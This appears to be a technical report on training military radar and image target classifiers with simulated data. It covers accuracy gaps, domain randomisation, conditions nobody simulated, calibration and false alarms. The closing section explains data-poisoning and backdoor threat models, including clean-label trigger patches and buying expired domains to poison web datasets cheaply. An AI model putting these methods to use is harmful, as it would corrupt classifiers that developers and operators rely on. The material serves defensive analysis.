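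Networks take such shortcuts with real images too. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 MSTAR image, which removed the vehicle and left a thin frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The details of the MSTAR flights that might explain this are not public.

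Shaya also tested a newer set, ATRNet-STAR, which covers 40 civilian vehicles in five scenes. After training in two simple scenes, a network given only the background scored 75.6 per cent on held-out images from those scenes and 6.9 per cent in three new ones. In the new scenes, networks given the whole image scored 22.8 per cent and networks given only the vehicle scored 30.8 per cent, so the background was causing errors. A simulator has an advantage over a flight campaign here, because its user can break the link between background and label by giving every class the same random mixture of backgrounds.

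### SAMPLE and the 95 per cent result

The US Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE dataset in 2019 to study the gap under controlled conditions. Each measured image has a simulated partner that shows the same vehicle from the same angle. According to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, the researchers wanted to remove every difference they could control so that others could investigate those that remained.

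To make the simulated images match the measured ones, the dataset's makers started with 3D models from the original MSTAR programme, corrected errors in them, and posed the doors, hatches and equipment to match photographs taken during the radar flights. They checked parts as small as 3 cm, the radar's wavelength. They also copied the original pixel spacing and the way the radar formed its images. The simulation still used flat, empty ground, simplified physics, and vehicles without dents or dirt. These remaining differences were enough to cause a large drop in accuracy when a standard network trained on the simulated half was tested on the measured half.

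The standard experiment uses ten classes, with 806 pairs for training at depression angles of 14 to 16 degrees and 539 for testing at 17 degrees. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained on the simulated images alone and tested on the measured ones. They tried several known ways to stop a network from fitting its training images too closely, including adding random noise, switching off random parts of the network (dropout), blending pairs of images and their labels (mixup), and training towards slightly less than full certainty (label smoothing). A plain network scored 64 per cent and the best single network 91 per cent. Averaging the answers of several networks raised the score to almost 95 per cent.

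This was the first strong evidence that simulated images alone could be enough, but the conditions were unusually favorable. SAMPLE has one individual vehicle per class, and its simulations copy that same vehicle. Azimuths run only from 10 to 80 degrees, which leaves out the views from directly ahead, behind and the side. In 2022, Camus and colleagues pointed out that SAMPLE's creators had also shifted each measured image until its vehicle lined up with the simulated one. To do that in the field, an operator would have to know which vehicle was in the picture, which is what the classifier is supposed to determine.

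The French team then made the test slightly less favourable by undoing the shifts and adding MSTAR images of other individual T-72s and BMP-2s with slightly different equipment. The 3D models still matched the real vehicles for three quarters of the simulated training data. In a harder test, the team trained the same methods on its own MOCEM images, made from the generic 3D models, and tested them on MSTAR images of vehicles from all sides. The table gives the percentage of measured images that single networks identified correctly. "Shifts" means the team randomly moved the training images by up to five pixels so that the network would not depend on exact centring.

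| Training method | SAMPLE as released | Modified SAMPLE | Modified SAMPLE, shifts | MOCEM to MSTAR, shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 63.8 | 33.6 | 38.5 | 43.1 |
| Adversarial training | 76.8 | 39.7 | 47.8 | 54.5 |
| Noise, dropout, label smoothing | 91.1 | 47.9 | 54.8 | 31.4 |
| Noise, dropout, mixup | 90.3 | 49.2 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| Noise, dropout, adversarial training | 89.5 | 47.0 | 66.1 | 36.9 |

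The best accuracy on the modified test was 66.1 per cent, down from 89.5 per cent on the original test for the same method, with a single network used in both cases. The 95 per cent reported in 2021, a common point of comparison, came from averaged networks and so overstates the drop. The experiment changed the alignment and the vehicles together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

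The ranking of the methods also changed. Label smoothing with noise and dropout came first on SAMPLE but did worse than a plain network in the hardest test, so a developer who relied on SAMPLE scores would have chosen badly. The training run would not have revealed the problem, because all the methods learned the simulated images well. Without the random shifts, none of them correctly identified more than 27 per cent of the MSTAR vehicles.

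The 2021 result still shows that a network can learn from simulated images when someone has copied the target almost exactly, but such copying is rarely possible with an opponent's tank. Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, who created SAMPLE, have since widened their test. *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR* adds the rest of the public MSTAR images and defines experiments with more varied targets and with vehicles outside the known classes.

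### Two simulators compared

Studies of simulated radar data usually differ in their 3D models, materials, training methods and test images, so it is hard to judge the simulators from their scores. Camus and colleagues removed most of these differences when they compared MOCEM, which searches for standard shapes, with Salsa, which uses ray tracing. Both programs used the same 3D models, materials and grid of angles, and the classifiers had the same design and training procedure. All the classifiers were tested on the measured MSTAR test images.

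| Simulated training images | Accuracy on measured MSTAR images |
|---|---|
| MOCEM | 80.58% |
| Salsa | 86.35% |
| Both | 87.91% |

The 5.77-point difference corresponds to about 185 of the 3,203 test images. This is a large effect for a choice of method that leaves the images looking much alike to people.

The ground may explain part of the difference. Salsa's rays bounced off a rough simulated surface, while the team had switched off MOCEM's optional mirror reflections. In a later experiment by Camus and colleagues, Salsa's images with flat ground led to only 79.4 per cent accuracy, close to MOCEM's score. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

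The comparison isolates one source of error because both programs share the same optical approximations, the "fast image" mode and every fault in the 3D models. These shared errors do not show up in the difference between the programs, so 5.77 points is not an estimate of the whole gap between simulation and reality.

Combining the two programs' images raised accuracy by about 1.6 points, or about 50 more images classified correctly. The team expected this because each program simplifies the physics in a different way, so the two sets together should cover more of the real variation. That is plausible, but the combined set also contains twice as many images, which might explain some of the gain.

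The remaining errors are unevenly distributed across vehicle types. The classifiers recognised 99 per cent of the bulldozers but only 76.1 per cent of the T-72s. They labelled 20.4 per cent of the T-72 images as T-62s, which are also Soviet-designed main battle tanks of similar size. When the team counted the two tanks as one class, accuracy rose to 92.14 per cent, so confusion between them made up about a third of all errors. Such a mistake is harmless to an analyst who only wants to know whether a tank is present, but it matters a great deal to one trying to identify the unit that owns it.

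The French team has tested many versions of its method on the same public images, which can favour choices that happen to suit those images. However, the team reports similar results from a single-blind trial with other vehicles, another radar and different viewing angles, in which the people who made the simulated images and trained the classifiers never saw the test data.

Accuracy on MSTAR with generic 3D models has improved little since, staying between 86 and 88 per cent. In August 2026, Camus and colleagues published results for classifiers trained on images that covered many kinds of ground. Single classifiers averaged 86.5 per cent and a group of five reached 87 per cent, slightly below the two-simulator result. The wider training set was meant mainly to make the classifiers less sensitive to changes of ground, not to raise the score on a single field.

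### How well real training images would do

Networks trained on measured MSTAR images score about 99 per cent on the standard test, which suggests that training on simulated images lowers accuracy by 11 points. The true loss is probably smaller, because the standard test uses images of the same individual vehicles, in the same places, as the training set.

To estimate the effect, Camus and colleagues trained a network on real images that included only one of the three T-72s and one of the three BMP-2s. It scored 93.4 per cent on the T-72 it had seen in training and 71.6 per cent on the others. For the BMP-2, the figures were 80.5 and 67.7 per cent. Their classifiers trained on simulated images scored 77.2 per cent on the T-72 and 80.2 per cent on the BMP-2, higher than the network trained on real images scored on vehicles it had not seen.

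The comparison covers only two classes, and it somewhat favors simulation because the network trained on real images was an older design without the extra techniques used for the one trained on simulated images. But a drop of 22 points between one T-72 and another is hard to dismiss. Part of the apparent gap between simulated and real images comes from differences between individual vehicles.

Detecting a vehicle is easier than identifying its type. The detectors that Camus and colleagues trained on pasted vehicles found real vehicles at least as well as simulated ones. The better detector had an average precision of 91.4 on real vehicles and 88.1 on simulated ones when its boxes only had to fit the vehicles loosely. A detector can rely on the bright, compact echo that all these vehicles share, whereas a classifier needs the small details that simulators and 3D models most often get wrong.

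### Making simulated images look measured

One remedy is to retouch simulated radar images with a generative adversarial network, which has worked better on them than on the landmine renders. *Realistic SAR data augmentation using machine learning techniques* (2019) describes several versions, including one that translates images between the simulated and measured domains, and reports that such processing improved classification of measured images. Camus and colleagues cite two studies, one of them their own, that reached almost 95 per cent accuracy this way, and a third that reached only 55 per cent with a different type of network.

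The retouching network needs real images to imitate. If those include the target, the developer could also have used them to train the classifier. If they show only other vehicles, the network has no examples of how the target's simulated echoes differ from its real ones. Camus and colleagues found in earlier work that these networks could not refine classes missing from their training data. The method is therefore least useful for new enemy vehicles, for which developers most need simulated images.

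### Adding a few real images

Developers can also train a network on simulated images and then adjust it with a small number of real ones. The network learns the general structure of radar signatures from the simulated images, and the real ones correct the details. Raeker, Hill and colleagues found that good simulated data could cut the number of measured images needed by more than half without loss of accuracy. *Augmenting Simulations for SAR ATR Neural Network Training* (2020) reports over 95 per cent accuracy on SAMPLE when measured images made up just 1 per cent of the training set and the simulated ones imitated known differences between simulation and measurement. Accuracy was 89.6 per cent when the simulated images did not imitate those differences. One per cent of a set as small as SAMPLE is about a dozen images, or roughly one per vehicle.

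Both results come from simulations closely matched to the MSTAR vehicles, but other evidence is less encouraging. In *Graph pretraining approach to utilize synthetic data for SAR ATR*, Parks, Gauch and colleagues (2024) tried two natural ways of transferring knowledge from simulated images when measured ones were limited. Neither worked, and they then proposed a different kind of pre-training. Whether transfer succeeds evidently depends on details of the training, and it always requires at least a few labelled images of the target.

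A large stock of real radar images of other things does not replace real images of the targets. Shaya compared SARATR-X, a network pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images, with one pre-trained on ordinary photographs. After further training on MSTAR, both scored 99.1 per cent. With the vehicle blacked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2 per cent and the other network 73.3, so the radar pre-training had made it better at using the background. SARATR-X also did worse in the new scenes of ATRNet-STAR, although published results there rank the two networks the other way round. Shaya suspects that the radar pre-training teaches the texture of terrain. The tests used only measured images, so they do not show how SARATR-X would perform after training on simulated data.

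### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation works without any real images of the target. Kim and colleagues express the idea by splitting an image into features that hold in every domain, Z_shared, and features peculiar to the simulator, Z_sim. Randomising the second kind should leave the network with

p(Z_shared, y) = ∫ p(Z_shared, Z_sim, y) dZ_sim,

a distribution in which the simulator's peculiarities no longer help to predict the class.

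Their method fits three bell curves to the brightness values in each image. Two mostly describe the ground and the shadow, and the third describes the bright points of the vehicle. The software adds random noise, then changes the average of the two darker curves by up to 60 per cent and their spread by up to 40 per cent. It leaves the third curve unchanged because large changes there destroyed information about the vehicle. With no real images in training, the accuracy of ResNet18, a standard network, rose from 52 to 94.7 per cent on SAMPLE's measured images. The study's seven other networks also improved, to between 87.5 and 94.4 per cent. ResNet18 still scored 93.5 per cent after the team cut out the measured vehicles and placed them on other measured ground.

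This matches the 2021 result with a single network instead of several, and the test on new backgrounds makes it more convincing. However, the vehicles are still SAMPLE's carefully matched ones. Randomly changing the ground corrects SAMPLE's known fault, a uniform background, but does little to correct a vehicle model whose turret is the wrong shape.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the network's task harder in a calculated way. For each training image x with label y, the software computes the gradient g of the network's error with respect to the pixels, that is, the direction in which small changes would increase the error most. It then trains on

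x′ = x + r g / ‖g‖,

where r sets the size of the change. The label stays the same. A network that depended on a faint clue would lose it under such a change, so training pushes the network towards stronger features that are more likely to survive the move to real images. The "adversary" here is part of the developer's own software.

Camus and colleagues combined the technique with domain randomisation and randomly erased half of each vehicle's brightest points. They trained a classifier for MSTAR on generic MOCEM images, removing one component at a time to measure what each contributed.

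| Training recipe, each line adding to the one above | Accuracy on MSTAR |
|---|---|
| Plain ResNet18 | 23.5% |
| Random shifts of position | 43.1% |
| Other domain randomisation | 50.5% |
| Adversarial training | 66.7% |
| Larger network (DenseNet121) | 73.4% |
| Averaging over networks and shifted copies of the test image | 75.3% |

The first two rows apply only if the developer guessed the brightness of the real ground correctly. With the worst guess the team tried, the figure in the second row drops to 25.5 per cent, and randomisation then adds 25 points instead of 7. Much of the value of randomisation therefore comes from protecting against a wrong guess.

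Later versions of this recipe produced the 80 to 88 per cent results described above. About 4 points came from a small improvement in the images, which now account for where an echo falls within a pixel. Adversarial training is still limited because it makes small changes to pixel values, whereas a missing fuel drum or a turned turret alters the whole pattern of echoes. Camus and colleagues say in their August 2026 paper that they plan to rotate the turrets and add or remove fuel tanks in the 3D models.

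## What happens under conditions nobody simulated

A simulator varies only the settings that its developers choose to vary. The training images of Camus and colleagues, for example, contain no tank with a turned turret. Camouflage and objects that hide part of a vehicle also change its radar echo, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field. Classifiers often lose accuracy when such conditions differ from those in the training images. A developer's options for reducing the loss depend on whether the training set has too few examples of a condition or none.

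### Rare conditions and absent ones

Suppose that 1 per cent of a simulated set of 21,600 images shows snow, but 30 per cent of the images in use will. The 216 snow images have little influence on training, so the developer gives each one more weight. The right weight for an image x with label y is

w(x, y) = p_real(x, y) / p_sim(x, y).

If the simulation is otherwise accurate, this comes to 0.30 / 0.01 = 30 for a snow image and 0.70 / 0.99 ≈ 0.71 for any other. The weighted errors in simulation then match the errors in the field on average. But training also depends heavily on the 216 snow images and any oddities they share. The weighted set is equivalent to only about 2,300 equally weighted images by a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². A developer with a fast simulator would do better to make more snow images.

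If the simulator has no snow setting, p_sim(x, y) = 0 for every snow image. The weight then has a zero denominator, and the training set has no snow image to apply it to. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the medical example of a dataset that includes only men, which no weighting can make representative of the general population.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, proved both cases. In terms of a classifier h's error rate, their argument gives

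ε_real(h) = weighted simulated error + P_real(h is wrong and the condition is absent from the simulation).

When the simulation covers every condition that occurs in the field, the last term is zero and the weighted error is correct. Otherwise the weighted error omits that term. Suppose a classifier trained without snow gets 10 per cent of snow-free images wrong and 80 per cent of snow images wrong. If 30 per cent of the field images contain snow, the classifier's real error is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 80 = 31 per cent. The weighted error includes only 7 of those 31 points, and reweighting can reduce only those 7.

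A classifier may do well on a condition it has never seen, but nothing guarantees it. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with points in a grid of four squares, where the training points come from only the left two. The weighted classifier also handled the right-hand squares well in one version of the problem, but failed completely in another. Their remedy is to add a few labelled examples from the missing region to the training set, which somebody has to collect first. They also warn that statistical tests can detect that two distributions differ, but are poor at detecting whether part of one is missing from the other.

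In practice, the distinction between rare and absent is not sharp. Simulated sensor noise gives almost any image a tiny probability, so p_sim is seldom exactly zero. But if random noise would produce the echo of a turned turret less than once in a billion images, the turned turret is effectively absent. Domain randomisation varies a simulator's existing settings more widely but adds no new ones. Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude that more varied training cannot guarantee coverage of the conditions a system will meet in use, because some cannot be anticipated.

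### The ground-surface experiment

In August 2026 Camus and colleagues published an unusually clean measurement of how much performance suffers when training data lacks one condition, in this case the ground beneath the vehicle, which alters its echo. The team used the Salsa simulator to make ten versions of its 21,600 training images, one with flat ground and nine with rough surfaces. The versions differed only in the ground, and all ten took about 70 minutes to make. For comparison, the team also trained on images without any reflections between vehicle and ground.

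Each rough surface is defined by its height variation (the standard deviation of its height) and its correlation length (roughly the width of its bumps). The team trained three classifiers on each of the ten versions, tested them on the measured MSTAR images and averaged the results.

| Ground in the training images | Height variation | Correlation length | Accuracy on MSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target–ground reflections | – | – | 77.93% |
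| Flat | 0 | – | 79.43% |
| G1, smooth, like tarmac | 0.4 cm | 12 cm | 84.47% |
| G2, like short grass | 0.8 cm | 12 cm | 85.45% |
| G3, moderately rough bare soil | 1.2 cm | 12 cm | 86.42% |
| G4, gently undulating | 1 cm | 30 cm | 82.34% |
| G5, rolling | 2 cm | 30 cm | 83.36% |
| G6, moderately rugged | 3 cm | 30 cm | 85.08% |
| G7, strongly undulating | 4.5 cm | 30 cm | 85.58% |
| G8, highly rugged | 6 cm | 30 cm | 85.53% |
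| G9, extremely rough | 8 cm | 30 cm | 85.93% |

Simulating the ground as flat hurt results more than simulating the wrong roughness. Results with flat ground were 3 to 7 points lower than with rough surfaces, while the best and worst rough surfaces differed by only 4 points. Even bumps a few millimetres high recovered 5 points. A perfectly smooth surface reflects like a mirror and produces strong, sharply directed echoes that real soil breaks up. The moisture of the simulated soil made little difference.

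Many of the gaps between neighbouring rows are within MSTAR's sampling error of about a point. The advantage of narrower bumps looks more solid. In each pair of surfaces with the same average slope (G1 and G4, G2 and G5, G3 and G6), the one with narrower bumps gave better results, by 1.3 to 2.1 points. The MSTAR field may have had finely textured ground, though the team had no measurements of it. The team learned that G3 was best by testing on the real images, so a developer preparing for an unknown battlefield could not have picked it in advance.

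The team responded by training on all nine surfaces. Each time the training software picked an image, it chose one of the ground versions at random, so the amount of training stayed the same. Individual classifiers trained this way did as well as those trained on the best single surface, and a group of five produced the team's 87 per cent result on MSTAR.

MSTAR cannot show whether such a classifier still works when the ground changes, because its vehicles probably all stood on the same field. The team therefore simulated a copy of the MSTAR test set, with the same 3,203 viewing angles, on nine kinds of ground. It also added perturbations of the kind used in adversarial training, to stand in for the differences between simulated and real images.

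Classifiers trained on one kind of ground averaged 93.02 per cent when tested on the same kind, and an average of 3.67 points less on other kinds. Classifiers trained on all nine kinds averaged 93.59 per cent, ranging from 91.67 per cent on the roughest ground to 94.86 per cent on G3.

The wider training set clearly restored robustness, but only to variation the designers had thought of. The test surfaces were new random examples of the same nine types used in training. All nine are bare surfaces with random bumps, including the one described as short grass, and none has snow, rubble, standing crops or trees. The classifiers trained on a single ground are a better guide to performance on an unforeseen surface, because the test included eight types they had not trained on. Their loss of 3.67 points probably understates the loss on such a surface, because a ploughed field under snow differs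 from all nine types by more than they differ from one another.

### Why a simulated test can flatter a classifier

The same training approach scored 93.59 per cent on simulated tests and 87 per cent on real images, a difference of 6.6 points. The figures are not strictly comparable, because only the simulated images had added perturbations. Without them, the simulated score would presumably have been higher and the difference larger.

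The simulated test was easier because its images have the same faults as the training images. Both sets come from the same ten 3D models, materials and simplified optics. A false corner like the one on the team's earlier BTR-60 model would appear in the test images too, so a classifier that relied on it would still identify the vehicle correctly. A simulated test can therefore show whether a classifier is sensitive to a setting that the developer varies, but it cannot reveal errors common to both sets.

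Simulated tests are still useful. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work in which such tests reproduced many of the trends seen in real tests of object detectors, and they recommend changing one factor at a time to find out which one causes a failure. The ground experiment supports this. In its simulated test, a wrong ground lowered the score by an average of 3.67 points, and on real images the spread between rough grounds was 4 points. The simulated test got the size of the effect about right but overestimated overall accuracy.

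Tests on real data can also overstate performance. *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark of landmine detectors for drones and ground vehicles, found that the detectors ranked differently on images similar to the training set than on images from new conditions. Larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. A buyer who chose the top detector on familiar images might well have chosen the wrong one for new conditions.

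### A new viewing angle

Camus and colleagues simulated depression angles of 16 to 18 degrees and tested at 15, so every test image was within one degree of a training angle. Shaya measured the loss in performance from larger gaps, using real radar images of 40 civilian vehicles at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Each network trained on 230 images per vehicle, regardless of how many angles they covered, and was then tested on images from the angles left out of its training.

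Networks trained at a single angle identified 83 to 89 per cent of the vehicles when tested at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Guessing would score 2.5 per cent. Networks trained at other angles did worst at 60 degrees, the steepest view, where none scored above 41.6 per cent. Shaya suggests that shadows and the strongest reflections change fastest there, but did not test this.

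Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, because each added angle left fewer images from the most useful one. A network trained only on images from 30 degrees scored 71.0 per cent at 45 degrees. Replacing some of those images with ones from 60 degrees, so that the training angles lay on both sides of the test angle, gave 71.3 per cent. Using images from 15 degrees instead of 60 lowered the score to 63.9 per cent.

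A simulator removes that trade-off. Generating 331,200 images to cover every degree from 15 to 60 would take less than two hours at the speed Camus and colleagues report for Salsa. Simulation can therefore cover viewing angle quickly, provided that someone specifies the angles. The problem remains open for measured data. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the images Shaya used, found that viewing angle changed a target's appearance more than radar band or polarisation did, and offered no good method for handling large changes of angle or scene.

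A gap in the training images is worse when it affects only some vehicles than when it affects all of them. Shaya trained networks on images of 30 vehicles at two angles and 10 others at only the first angle, then tested the networks at the second angle. The table compares accuracy on those 10 "missing" vehicles with accuracy when no vehicle had training images at the test angle.

| Gap between the two angles | No vehicle has images at the test angle | Only the 10 vehicles lack them | Share of the 10 vehicles' images labelled as one of the other 30 |
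|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Random guessing would have assigned 75 per cent of the labels to the other 30 vehicles. Shaya's explanation is that the network associates the look of the second angle with the 30 vehicles it was trained on at that angle. It still identified those 30 correctly 69 to 86 per cent of the time, so an operator would have had little reason to distrust it there.

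Armies' image collections are likely to be lopsided in this way, covering their own vehicles from more angles than an opponent's. The same mechanism could produce a similar shortcut if a developer used measured images for friendly vehicles and simulated ones for enemy vehicles, though Shaya did not test that mixture. The network might learn to associate the look of measured images with friendly vehicles. Since every image in use is measured, it could then label enemy vehicles as friendly.

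### Camouflage and added armour

Camouflage is a condition that an opponent creates on purpose. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They then tested it on 303 real photographs of seven of those types under foliage, netting or multispectral covers, which are designed to hide a vehicle from infrared and radar sensors as well as from the eye. The detector's score on the stricter form of mAP fell from 86.6 to 56.8.

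The team next used Qwen, an image-editing model, to add camouflage to the training photographs. For comparison, it simply drew black bars across them.

| Training images | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncamouflaged only | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With camouflage added by Qwen | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
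| With camouflage added by Qwen after extra training on real examples | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

The black bars account for nearly half of Qwen's overall gain, so part of the benefit came from practice at recognising half-hidden vehicles. Realistic branches and nets helped further. On multispectral covers, both methods scored below the detector that had seen no camouflage. Qwen had probably seen few pictures of such covers, and a written description did not make up for that. Adapting Qwen with 14 real photographs of the covers raised the score on them slightly above the starting point. Raising the share of edited images from a quarter to a half brought that score to 79.8 but lowered the overall score to 64.9.

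The designers had anticipated this condition, but their generative model still could not generate images of it. Synthetic training data therefore lacks the conditions the model cannot depict, as well as those its users fail to anticipate.

None of this reduced accuracy on uncamouflaged vehicles, where the scores stayed between 85.6 and 87.7. But the test photographs are mostly ground-level close-ups in which the vehicle is plainly visible, and the detector mainly had trouble telling similar types apart. From a drone, a net might hide the vehicle altogether, so the 30-point fall is weak evidence of how the detector would perform from above.

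Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how improvised armour, such as a welded anti-drone cage, affects a radar classifier. A cage adds metal bars and corners that could produce new bright echoes and hide others. The closest comparison is the 22-point drop that Camus and colleagues found when a network trained on one T-72 was tested on others with slightly different equipment. A cage changes a tank's outline far more than those differences do, so the loss could be larger. A developer who knew about cages could add them to the 3D model.

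### Reports from the field

The best public accounts of unforeseen conditions in operations concern Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about it, described several failures to The Wire China in 2026. In one, the accuracy of early algorithms trained on footage from the Middle East fell to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different.

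In Ukraine in 2022 the algorithms failed on tanks and on objects in snow. They could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so commanders could not use them to assess damage. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The Americans then collected satellite images of the Russian columns on the road to Kyiv and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms. The scores began to recover after that. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview, adds that some of this retraining happened overnight.

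These findings come from a journalist, not a published test. Manson does not say how the scores were computed or how many images they covered. The algorithms were trained on real footage, so simulation cannot explain the failures. The findings do agree with the theory. New labelled images of the missing conditions restored the scores, but those images became available only after the invasion had begun.

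More data does not always solve the problem. In 2023 the programme began collecting images of Chinese ships on a large scale, and its algorithms can now sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. On small vessels with a single camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

Other conditions change too slowly for anyone to notice. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, mentions dirt building up on sensors, gradual changes in the landscape and updates to a sensor's software. It also says that a model trained without data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in the cold.

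### The Air Force missile test

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by Defense One in December 2021, reports a test described by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. An experimental program for recognising surface-to-surface missiles had worked well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. On data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was correct about 25 per cent of the time.

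Simpson was more troubled by the program's confidence. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," he said. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

The article does not say that the training data were synthetic, and mentions synthetic images only as something researchers increasingly use when real ones are scarce. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test does not show which of them caused the failure. The Air Force figures come from a general's remarks, without a sample size or a definition of accuracy. The story is good evidence that such a failure occurred, but we can learn little from it about how common these failures are.

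### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. In a calibrated model, 90 per cent of the answers given with 90 per cent confidence are correct:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every c.

To measure the calibration error, a tester sorts N answers into groups of similar confidence, compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence, and averages the differences:

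calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b. However the tester chooses the groups, the result is at least as large as the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence.

Simpson's remark has two possible meanings, and the program was badly miscalibrated under either. If he meant that its average confidence was 90 per cent, its calibration error was at least |0.25 − 0.90| = 0.65, or 65 percentage points. If he meant that it was highly confident about 90 per cent of the images, at least 65 per cent of all the images received a confident wrong answer, because the program was right about only 25 per cent of them.

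The usual design of a classifier makes such errors easy. The network gives each class k a score z_k, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

If a classifier gives three classes scores of 5, 2 and 1, the formula assigns the first class a confidence of 94 per cent. Scores of −5, −8 and −9 produce the same 94 per cent, because only the differences between scores count. An image that resembles none of the classes can therefore receive as much confidence as a perfect match. The formula has no outcome for "something else" unless the developer adds one.

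Developers can correct overconfidence by rescaling confidence scores using held-out images, but the correction is valid only for similar images. If a change of sensor cuts accuracy from 90 to 25 per cent and leaves confidence unchanged, a well-calibrated model becomes overconfident by 65 percentage points. The National Academies report states that AI models cannot reliably detect when data fall outside the range of their training, so users cannot depend on a low confidence score to warn them. Shaya describes the mislabelled "missing" vehicles as confident misidentifications, but the published results for that experiment give only the chosen labels, not the confidence scores.

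### When targets are rare

Even a modest loss of accuracy can swamp an analyst with false alarms if the targets are rare. In a hypothetical example, a drone force films 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. Under familiar conditions, its classifier detects 90 per cent of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other vehicles, so the analyst receives 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones. Under unforeseen conditions, detection falls to 60 per cent and false alarms rise to 10 per cent, so the analyst receives 60 correct alerts and 990 false ones.

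| | Familiar conditions | Unforeseen conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers detected | 90 | 60 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alerts | 495 | 990 |
| Share of alerts that are launchers | 15.4% | 5.7% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 95.0% | 89.7% |

An analyst who had to check between six and seven alerts to find one launcher now has to check between seventeen and eighteen, and the classifier misses four times as many launchers. Overall accuracy falls by only about 5 points, which might look tolerable in a test report. The analyst cannot see the 40 missed launchers, only that alerts have become more frequent, which could equally mean that more launchers have arrived.

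The share of alerts that are genuine follows from Bayes' rule. If π is the proportion of launchers, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

P(launcher | alert) = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

In a test set with equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, π is 0.5 and 94.7 per cent of the first classifier's alerts would be correct. In the field, π is 0.01 and only 15.4 per cent are correct. Standard test sets such as MSTAR contain hundreds of images of every class, so their scores do not measure this drop.

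Reweighting can correct for a change in how common launchers are, because the training set contains both launchers and other vehicles. The developer multiplies the odds from the balanced test, 18 to 1, by the real ratio of launchers to other vehicles, 1 to 99, and gets odds of 2 to 11, or a probability of 15.4 per cent. In wartime the real ratio is usually a guess. The correction also requires values of d and f for the conditions in use, and no one has measured these for conditions nobody foresaw.

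## How poisoned data could enter a military training set

All the failures described so far can happen by accident. An adversary who can influence the training data could also cause one on purpose and choose which vehicles the classifier misclassifies.

### What the attacker changes, knows and wants

A threat model sets out what an attacker can change, what they know and what error they want to cause. A poisoner can change images, labels or both, and the poisoning rate is the share of the training set they alter. A crude poisoner might label a picture of a tank "lorry", which anyone who looks at the picture can spot. In a clean-label attack, the label is correct, but the attacker has added something to the picture for the model to learn.

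Research on poisoning has studied two kinds of error, according to *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025). Work from 2012 showed that an attacker who controls part of the training data can lower a simple classifier's overall accuracy. By 2017 researchers were planting backdoors, which are learned errors that appear only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. An enemy would usually prefer a backdoor, because the developer's tests might reveal an overall loss of accuracy.

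The attacker's problem has a standard form. If D is the clean training data and P the poisoned examples, the attacker picks P to

maximise A(θ_P), where θ_P = argmin_θ Σ_{(x,y) ∈ D ∪ P} loss(θ; x, y).

θ stands for the model's settings, θ_P for the settings that training produces, and A for how often the trained model makes the desired error. An attacker who knows D and the network's design can work out θ_P in advance. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to test the attack on a substitute, and the result may not carry over.

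*Mirage* (2026), a study of detectors that use laser scans, assumes an attacker with little access. The attacker slips a few examples into the training set, perhaps through a third party that distributes data, but does not control the network or its training. Each example shows an object with a patch attached, and its label and bounding box are correct. After training, attaching the patch to another object should make the detector report the wrong class. These assumptions suit a military attacker well, since an enemy will rarely be able to observe a classifier's training.

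### Public datasets

Many image collections from the web are lists of addresses from which each user downloads the pictures separately. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report for the Israeli think tank INSS, explains that an attacker can buy listed domains whose registration has lapsed and put new pictures at the old addresses, while the list stays the same. Researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich showed in 2023 that about $60 would be enough to poison 0.01 per cent of such a dataset, which would be 500 pictures in a collection of 5 million.

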